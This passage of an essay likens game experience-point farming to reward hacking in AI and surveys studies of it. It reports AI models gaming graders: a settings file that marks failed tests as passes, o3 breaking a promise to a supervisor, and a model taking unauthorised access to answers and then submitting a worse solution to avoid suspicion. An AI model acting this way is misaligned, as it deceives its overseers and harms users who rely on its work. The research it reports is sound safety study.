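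*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the damage depends on how large the errors can be. If the errors follow a bell curve, the damage is mild. But if huge errors are much more common than huge differences in skill, a higher score can go with less skill among the top scorers. For example, if a bug occasionally gave a million XP to whoever was standing nearby, the ordinary players it hit would rank above the best players.

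The extremal form appears when scores leave the range in which people observed the link. In the invented game, ten quests give a total of 60,000 XP, and each adds a chapter of the story. Designers who studied only players doing those quests would conclude that more XP means more story. Every point beyond 60,000 comes from goblins. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change is abrupt.

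In the causal form, the designers break the link themselves. They might notice that people with level 20 characters know the map and rarely quit, and so start every newcomer at level 20. The newcomers would have the level without knowing the map. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a similar example for language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

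The adversarial form involves someone whose aims differ from those of the people using the measure. In one version, that person knows the measure and acts on it, like a player who hears that a guild recruits by XP and pays a veteran for a boost. In the other, called the cobra effect, the person only needs an incentive. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people started breeding them. If a game's designers gave XP for killing wolves because they wanted a safer road, hunters might spare enough wolves to keep the supply going. The hunters would need to know that killing wolves earns XP, but not how the game calculates the award or why the designers want the wolves dead.

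So only the adversarial form can require somebody to understand the measure, and even then not always in detail. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of the list, objected that "adversarial" is very broad and is defined by agents, while the other forms are mostly statistical. The objection has some force, because a boosted recruit misleads the guild in the same way as a lucky one. In both cases, XP includes something other than skill. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that agents often work by causing or worsening the other kinds of failure.

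### Exploits found by trial and error

A simple program could find the goblin camp. It tries each activity for 40 minutes, records one number at the end, and then mostly repeats the activity with the higher number. The quest gives 6,000 and the camp 8,000, so the program settles at the camp. It contains no information about goblins, levels or what the designers wanted. Reinforcement learning is a more elaborate version of this search. This is how the boat found its lagoon and a NetHack agent learned to kill its pet without a description of the scoring rules.

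The program does need feedback, so a secret tally that the game never acted on couldn't guide its search. But the feedback needn't reach any player as a number. Suppose the guild replaced the ten members with the least XP each week, and newcomers copied the habits of those who stayed. Over time the whole guild could end up at the goblin camp, even though no member had compared the camp with the quest.

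Trial and error can reveal an exploit only if one of the attempts happens to use it. If an exploit requires ten particular button presses in a row on a controller with eight buttons, random pressing will get the sequence right about once in a billion attempts, while a player who has read the sequence in a guide needs only one attempt.

### How a discovery spreads

*Optimizing Play* (Paul, 2011) describes theorycrafting as the use of statistics and mathematical models to work out a game's underlying formulas. StarCraft players had used the word dismissively, for debates about how the game worked in theory rather than in practice. World of Warcraft players began theorycrafting in earnest after the Burning Crusade expansion of 2007. They tested their ideas by repeatedly casting spells at Dr. Boom, a computer-controlled character that ordinary attacks couldn't kill. Blizzard later put training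 dummies in every major city for the same purpose.

Much of this work appeared on the forum of a guild called Elitist Jerks. Almost half a million people read it each month, only about 5% of the game's players, but many leading guilds expected applicants to know such findings. One guild told players who didn't want to theorycraft not to apply. Players could also use the results without repeating the analysis. Paul quotes one who said he was "no theorycrafter" but had adopted the standard set of abilities for his character because it did more damage.

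Guides also make small advantages worthwhile. If a player spends 20 hours on tests that earn nothing and finds a farm that yields 10% more, the player needs another 200 hours of farming to make up the lost time. Everyone who reads about the farm in a guide gets the extra 10% from the first hour.

Most theorycrafting doesn't game the metrics, because designers want players to get better at killing dragons. But it favours whatever players can count. One blogger Paul quotes pointed out that a professor who gives twice as many lectures isn't twice as good, and said judging healers by how much they heal has the same problem. Paul's 2024 book, also called *Optimizing Play*, warns of a tragedy of the commons, in which each player benefits from using the best tactic but the game becomes stale for everyone.

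Theorycrafters can also be wrong. In 2009 some players claimed that Blizzard had secretly reduced the rate at which warriors gain rage, the resource they spend on attacks. Blizzard investigated and found that the formula hadn't changed recently. The players had used outdated numbers.

### Hidden XP rates in Destiny 2

In November 2017 the Destiny 2 player EnergiserX showed that the game was giving less XP than it displayed. According to PC Gamer's *Bungie admits hidden scaling system changes Destiny 2 XP gains*, EnergiserX recorded a week of play and noted each XP award and how many pixels it added to the progress bar. The bar was 360 pixels long and a level took 80,000 XP, so each pixel stood for about 222 XP. A separate tool that read Bungie's data provided a check.

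When EnergiserX killed enemies slowly, the awards were accurate. In ordinary play, EnergiserX lost about half the displayed XP and lost much more in two public events in a row. EnergiserX estimated that the fastest players might receive as little as 4%, but acknowledged a decent margin of error.

Bungie's *XP in Destiny 2* (2017) confirmed that the game increased XP for long or fixed-length activities and reduced it for activities that players could repeat quickly. Bungie switched the system off immediately. In a later statement, quoted in GameSpot's *Destiny 2 Dev Says It "Betrayed" Players By Failing To Disclose Details*, Bungie said it had wanted slower activities to stay as rewarding as intense grinding without showing players confusing changes in XP. It admitted that keeping quiet had "betrayed the expectation of transparency".

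The hidden reduction cut the XP of players who farmed but gave them little reason to stop, because the screen still showed the full award. A visible reduction might have led them to switch to another activity. Secrecy also made Bungie's motives look worse, because each extra level brought a package of cosmetic items that Bungie also sold for money. EnergiserX estimated losing about $3 worth of these packages in three hours.

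Bungie then doubled the XP needed per level to 160,000. It confirmed this figure on 27 November, PC Invasion reported. The table shows how much displayed XP a player needed per level before and after both changes, assuming the displayed awards stayed the same.

| Share of displayed XP that the player had been receiving | Needed per level before | Needed per level after |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80,000 | 160,000 |
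| 50% | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 4% | 2,000,000 | 160,000 |

People who had played slowly now needed twice as long to gain a level, while the fastest grinders needed less than a tenth of the time they had before. According to Kotaku Australia, Bungie soon conceded that levelling had become too slow in some activities and began to adjust the rates.

### The Battlefield 6 cap

Battlefield 6 players found a similar discrepancy in October 2026, the week the game's fifth season began. *Battlefield 6 XP Cap Removed by Devs After Players Found It* (Co, 2026) reports that their end-of-match scores no longer matched the XP they received. Players investigated and found a cap of 300,000 XP on weapons, and apparently on overall progress too. They first thought the cap applied only in Portal, but after more tests they found it in ordinary matches.

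Co writes that the developers silently added the cap and removed it only when players found out. In its statement, the studio said that "backend configuration changes", meaning changes to settings on its servers, had caused "an unintended issue" with XP rates, and that it had reversed them. The statement doesn't mention a cap. The fix came within hours of the players' discovery.

Co doubted this explanation but admitted not knowing how a configuration change could produce a cap. Parreno (2026), in *Battlefield 6's Latest Update Revoked After It Makes Players Earn Less XP*, points out that the game had just started selling a $30 kit for skipping levels, which added to players' annoyance. The kit gives the studio a possible motive but doesn't show intent. A wrong number in a settings file could easily impose a cap. The studio had previously capped XP on bot servers, so a limit meant for those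 servers might have spread to others by mistake, though the studio hasn't offered that explanation.

### What models know about exploits

Researchers can control what a language model reads about exploits and then measure what it does. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Nathan Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) wrote two sets of documents with the help of an AI model. One set described a world where Anthropic's model Claude always reward hacks when it can, and the other described one where it never does. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking.

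The researchers trained several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set, or fell to 3.5% after training on the second. In Haiku, a smaller model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% or fell to 2.9%. Two other models didn't fit the pattern, as one showed no increase after the first set and the other showed no decrease after the second.

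In a separate test, the researchers showed Haiku the code that would grade its answers, with comments pointing out that a solution could overwrite the test. Even the version that had read that Claude always cheats tried this in only 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the version that had read neither set. So a model can be shown an exploit and hardly ever use it. But all the models hacked more when the researchers trained them in a setting that rewarded both honest and hacking solutions.

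The experiment used between 92 and 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on the subject, far more than a model's training data would normally include. Realistic further training removed most of the effect, including the attempts to overwrite tests. The documents also made claims about Claude's character, so they may have changed the model's predictions of its own behavior as well as its information about the subject.

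*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Yuepeng Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) examines exploits that pass from one model to another. The researchers trained small models on documents that described three ways to fool a grading program. The models then did reinforcement learning on hard programming problems with a grader that all three tricks could fool. They learned to use the tricks, even though the documents had called them misconduct.

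The researchers then gave other models some of the cheating model's solutions, labelled as teammates' work that had passed the grader. The solutions were for different problems, so copying one wouldn't help. Many included a settings file that made failed tests appear as passes. The table shows how often the second model cheated in its own solution.

| Model that saw the solutions | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
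|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Programming ability alone doesn't explain the differences, since GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer. A model needs both the ability to use the trick and a tendency to use it. Feedback changed GPT-5.5's behavior. When its first solution failed and it received the error report, it went on to cheat in 14.5% of those cases after seeing three examples and 24.9% after seeing ten.

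Both the documents and the reinforcement learning mattered. When the first model had only the reinforcement learning, none of the models that saw its solutions cheated, and when it had only the documents, their highest rate of cheating was 2.1%. These rates don't directly show how often the first model cheated, but first models with only one of the two rarely passed the flawed grader, which suggests that they had seldom found a working trick. Like the ten button presses, these exploits may be too unusual for a small model to find quickly by chance.

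In another experiment, the instructions described the three tricks and then invited the model to use them, allowed them, took no position, forbade them, or said that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them. Reinforcement learning led to cheating in all five cases, though forbidding the tricks or linking them to misaligned AIs delayed and slightly reduced it. The smallest Qwen model acknowledged 98.7% of its hacks when invited to cheat, but only 1.7% under the sternest warning. It could still identify the tricks as hacks when asked.

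Yuepeng Hu and colleagues also passed solutions along a chain of agents, each learning from the last. They calculate whether a rare trick will spread from

R = kθ / u.

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats after seeing exactly one hacked example, and u is its chance of solving a problem when none of the examples is hacked. If k is 5, θ is 0.1 and u is 0.8, R is 0.625, so the share of hacks among passing solutions shrinks at each step. On harder problems, where u might be 0.25, R is 2 and the share doubles at each step while it is still small, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the hacks.

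In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard problems, the agents wrote increasingly persuasive excuses for the trick in their code comments. Qwen3-235B cheated 87.1% of the time when given ten solutions from the sixth agent, compared with 15.6% when given ten from the model that started the chain. The later agents also hid the trick in more normal-looking code, so the excuses may not explain the whole increase.

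### Secrecy and its alternatives

Manheim thinks secrecy works best when people understand the goal but can't guess the measure. A measure is harder to keep secret when people can see someone collecting the data, and it becomes less secret as they receive rewards and work out what the rewards were for. Insiders may also leak it. He therefore prefers to use a secret measure once and then change it, as schools do with exam questions. Pupils who know what kinds of questions to expect still have an advantage, though.

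Secrecy also hurts honest participants. If they can't tell what earns a reward, they may think it's arbitrary and stop trying, or suspect that the people in charge are cheating them. Destiny 2 players with only an hour to level up couldn't choose their activities sensibly because the displayed XP was wrong. A game can keep some rules hidden without misleading anyone. A Blizzard designer told Paul's theorycrafters that unpublished formulas add "depth and a sense of exploration", and players could still measure the damage they did.

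Designers can hide the grader's code and the expected answers from a learning agent, which removes the exploits that depend on reading them. But they can't hide the reward and still train the agent on it, so the agent can find anything that reliably earns more reward by trial and error.

Randomising makes the return on an exploit uncertain. Suppose each goblin is worth 100 XP in some weeks and 50 in others, with equal chances, and players find out only when the week ends. An hour at the camp then gives either 12,000 or 6,000 XP, with an average of 9,000, the same as the quest. Players who dislike risk may choose the quest. But an agent trained to raise its average reward would respond just as if every goblin were worth 75 XP, so designers could set that value and avoid the uncertainty. Manheim says randomising can also be used to give different groups different rules and compare the results,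 but he warns that participants may find this unfair.

Diversifying means using several measures, so that an exploit of one earns less. If a game based levels on kills, quests and places visited, the goblin camp would be less useful, but a powerful helper could still carry a beginner through all three. Manheim makes the same point about schools, where testing more subjects doesn't help if pupils cheat on every test. Yuepeng Hu and colleagues blocked all three tricks with a second grader that ran solutions without the usual testing software. But both graders used the same test cases, so some solutions that had stored the expected answers passed both.

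Designers can also choose part of the measure after the play it scores. They might announce that kills, quests and exploration could all count towards a seasonal reward, then drop any measure that players had farmed heavily. The threat discourages farming, but someone who spent the season honestly killing monsters would lose out too. Manheim suggests limiting these decisions to adjusting the weights or discarding a measure, and leaving them to someone without a direct stake. The wait also makes the reward less motivating, and an agent can't learn from a reward that arrives only after its training has ended.

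The experiments on documents have led to a different proposal for secrecy, which is to keep descriptions of how AI might cause harm private. The Effective Altruism Forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* argues that publishing such descriptions could make future models more likely to act that way. The programming study gives this some support, because documents condemning the tricks still helped models learn them. But both experiments used large collections of documents written for the experiment. People who build graders also need descriptions of known tricks so they can block them. Developers could instead filter such descriptions out of the training text and leave them public.

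## Where does the analogy between players and AI systems break down?

The experiments with documents changed models' behavior by changing what they had read. A game company can't do this to its players, who arrive with their own ideas about what is worth doing. Some differences between players and AI systems affect how developers should deal with reward hacking, while others have narrowed as language models have improved.

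### Players can stop

A player at the goblin camp wants a higher level, but may also want to have fun, impress friends or spend time with them. These aims limit the farming, because a player who gets bored can go and rescue the blacksmith or switch the game off. An agent that starts with random behaviour has no such aims. Training shapes all its behaviour through the reward, so it doesn't get bored and stop circling the lagoon.

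Language models are a partial exception. They learn from large amounts of human text before reinforcement learning begins, and developers train them to be honest and helpful. Two of the models in Thaman's test took none of the available shortcuts. But a model's inclination to avoid shortcuts also comes from training, and more training can weaken it.

Game designers can draw players away from farming rewards by making the rest of the game more fun. AI developers have to change the reward, the task or what the agent learned beforehand. They also get less warning, because bored players complain and leave, while an agent carries on. Players also vary, so an exploit such as the idling programs in Team Fortress 2 may tempt only a few of them. A developer usually trains one model and runs many copies of it, so a bad habit appears wherever people use the model.

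### Reward is not a currency

Players can see their XP, plan how to get more and use it to become stronger. An agent's reward only guides its training. The agent can't save or spend the reward, and often never sees it.

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner based an influential argument on this difference, summing it up as "reward is not the optimization target". Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and steering towards the bin. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button, the presses don't strengthen any thoughts about it. Turner therefore expected the robot to care about putting rubbish away, and saw no particular reason for it to seize the button.

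Training favours whatever earns the most reward, but Turner argued that this need not produce agents that want reward, because training equally favours pursuing anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking reward. Evolution similarly favoured people who left many descendants, but most people care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible.

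Critics answered that doing the task and earning reward differ whenever the grader makes a mistake. An agent that aims at reward will exploit those mistakes and earn more reward than one that aims at the task, so training should gradually favour it. Others questioned how widely Turner's argument applies, since he was mainly discussing methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world for planning. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about his argument, mentions an objection by the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A program that predicts the reward from each possible plan and chooses the plan with the highest is clearly aiming at reward.

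Language models raise another problem for Turner. They are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner has accepted this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. But he still distinguishes finding an unintended way to pass a test from wanting the reward signal for its own sake, and he thinks nearly all observed reward hacking is the first kind.

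Good behaviour in training can't show what motivates an AI. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that an AI could earn high reward by pursuing reward, following a patchwork of habits or serving some unrelated long-term goal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* calls the patchwork a "kludge" and gives storing test answers and flattering users as examples.

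### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A researcher can learn more by making the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos in which OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described these preferences but didn't show any AI model acting on them.

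If the first copy then used double quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The researchers put these preferences in documents rather than in the prompt because a model might recognise a prompt instruction as a test.

They applied the method to four versions of o3 that had no safety training, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. Across 14 programming tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less.

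Another test required the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. An early version of o3 broke its promise in 40% of runs after the first set and 24% after the second. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

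These results come from a single training run, and the researchers had to refine their documents a good deal before the method worked reliably. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, so Turner's narrower claim could still be true. But late in training, o3 resembled players more than the boat did, because it reacted to news about the scoring much as players react to patch notes.

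The 2026 essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A player who spent months raising Acrobatics in Morrowind by jumping might keep jumping in a game that gives nothing for it, which would be a reflex. The essay accepts that models can adapt to what they think a grader wants, but argues that many of their faults in everyday use are reflexes, because they persist after a user asks them to stop. One of the researchers behind the o3 experiment replied that the evidence increasingly points to flexible pursuit. The difference matters to developers because convincing a model that the grader dislikes a shortcut should stop flexible pursuit, but may do little to a reflex.

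### What farming does to the farmer

A player who spends a weekend farming goblins for experience points doesn't change much as a person. But when Anthropic trained a model on programming tests it could cheat on, the model also became more deceptive in tests unrelated to programming.

Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks. Both models had learned to pass by editing the tests. The researchers gave them documents about two acceptable ways of building a list in code, a choice unrelated to editing tests. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points without the training in cheating and 86 points with it. In Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points without and 15 with. Both models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit a test, though to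 very different degrees.

People can change too, as value capture shows, and reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model worse in other ways. OpenAI ran some of Anthropic's tests for wider misbehaviour on o3 after the same reinforcement learning and found none, possibly because successful reward hacking had been rare during that training.

The damage is also harder to undo in a model. A person who has come to care only about a step count can notice this and reconsider, as Nguyen did with his climbing grades. When Valve caught players idling, it could take back their items. Correcting a faulty grader changes a model's future rewards, but the model keeps what it has already learned, so its developer has to train it further or return to an earlier version.

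### Who benefits from the number?

A game company may profit from grinding, so a progression system that keeps unhappy players online could be working exactly as its designers intended.

AI companies have commercial aims as well. If a company trained a chatbot to prolong conversations, a chatbot that kept lonely people talking all night would be doing what the company intended. Matching the reward more closely to the company's wishes wouldn't help those people. A developer therefore has to check what users want separately from what the company wants, as Højmark and colleagues did when they set the grader against each in turn.

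Players and AI systems also differ in whom the gaming harms. A player who farms experience points is the same person the game is meant to serve, and at least gets the level. When a language model games the tests for a program it writes, it affects someone else, who may not find out until the program fails.

### Knowing what the designer meant

Players usually have some idea of what the designers intended, while the agent in CoastRunners had none. Recent language models are closer to the players. They are trained on a great deal of text about what people usually want, and they sometimes describe a conflict between what was intended and what the grader rewards, then choose what the grader rewards. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an example, the late version of o3 planned to make the promise about the editing tool and then use the tool anyway. It wrote, "This is explicit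 deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement."

Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about grading or monitoring that lies outside a task's story. Tabletop players use the same word when someone acts on knowledge their character doesn't have. This reasoning became more common during o3's training, in at least one test even though the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. But it isn't a reliable guide to what a model is aiming at, because o3 used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, and a model can be wrong about what a test rewards.

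Unlike the boat, a language model can read a request to play fairly. Roth and colleagues gave five models either the rules of a game alone, the rules with an instruction to follow them, or an explicit ban on hacking. The models used planted exploits less under stricter instructions, but even the ban didn't stop them completely. Telling models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini used fewer exploits when threatened this way. A designer can tell a model what they want, but the model must also be inclined to do it.

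### When the reward was right all along

Reward hacking depends on a flaw in the reward. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns the wrong goal even though its reward was correct. In a new situation, it remains capable but uses its abilities to pursue that goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which in training had always earned the same reward as going to the coin.

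Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The reward rule stayed the same, but in those levels running right no longer reliably led to the coin.

In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this preference for colour and found that changing only the random seed used in training could make an agent prefer shape instead, so the same reward could produce either goal.

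*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert program that did this correctly, and it learned to follow the program. When the researchers substituted a program that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept losing points. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. This fits Turner's argument well, because reward had shaped the agent without becoming its goal.

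| | Reward hacking | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the reward | Yes | No |
| Reward when the problem appears | High | Low |
| Example | The boat circles for targets | The agent runs past the coin |
| Main remedy | Correct the reward | Train in more varied situations |

The CoinRun designers can fairly be blamed too, because their levels always put the coin at the end. But neither inspecting the reward function nor looking at the agent's excellent training score would have revealed this mistake. Finding it required moving the coin elsewhere in the level.

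Players come closest to this problem when they start to value XP, a means, as an end. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless. A player might likewise keep collecting XP after reaching the highest level.

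A game awards XP for killing a goblin, but the maze agent never got reward for collecting a key. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes a case closer to XP, noting that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they think will help them get it. Removing the reward for things that only help could fix such a function, but the maze agent's reward function had no such reward to remove.

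### What the analogy still predicts

The analogy suggests that agents will repeat an activity whenever its reward renews and exceeds the reward for finishing the task. The boat, the recovering shields in StarCraft and the healing loop in Pokémon Red all support this. Pokémon Red is the best evidence, because whether agents farmed the same reward depended on their starting creature. Loops also appear in language model training when developers reward individual steps, which fits the analogy.

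Even when a reward is renewable, an AI system may not learn to farm it sustainably. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent in a small simulated world for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when only a few remained. In a version where the trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, the agent wiped them out. A person who understood how the trees grew back could have avoided this without first losing the forest.

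The analogy also predicts that players and AI systems will switch to another exploit if a repair leaves one open. The evidence from games is strong, since Destiny's players found new places to farm and Team Fortress 2's players went from grinding achievements to faking playing time. Among AI systems, some of the cheating models that Yuepeng Hu and colleagues studied could still pass a second grading system by storing its answers. But not every repair has this result, since Thaman's changes removed most exploits and Civilization 4 ended the fiddling with taxes.

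OpenAI's results show how hard it can be to tell whether a fix has worked. OpenAI compared a late version of o3 with the released model, which had also had safety training. In a test about falsifying records, the share of runs with reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In an impossible programming task, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%, and in a test that gave the model a reason to underperform, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. False records also became rare in the first test, but OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had stopped writing those thoughts down.

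Finally, stronger search should find more exploits. An agent that makes millions of attempts can find tricks too rare for a player to discover by chance, and training can reinforce them each time they occur. Dharna and colleagues argue that the abilities of large pretrained models can "supercharge" older kinds of failure, though their evidence consists of selected anecdotes. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

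But a model that can find an exploit may not use it. In the games Roth and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest win rate without exploits (58.3%) and used an exploit in only 9.5% of sets. Grok 4.1 Fast had a lower win rate without exploits (50.7%) but used them in 28.5% of sets. Gemma 4 31B, the weakest player, used them in 9.0% of sets. The prediction is therefore safer for how many exploits a system could find than for how often it will use them, which also depends on what its training has rewarded.
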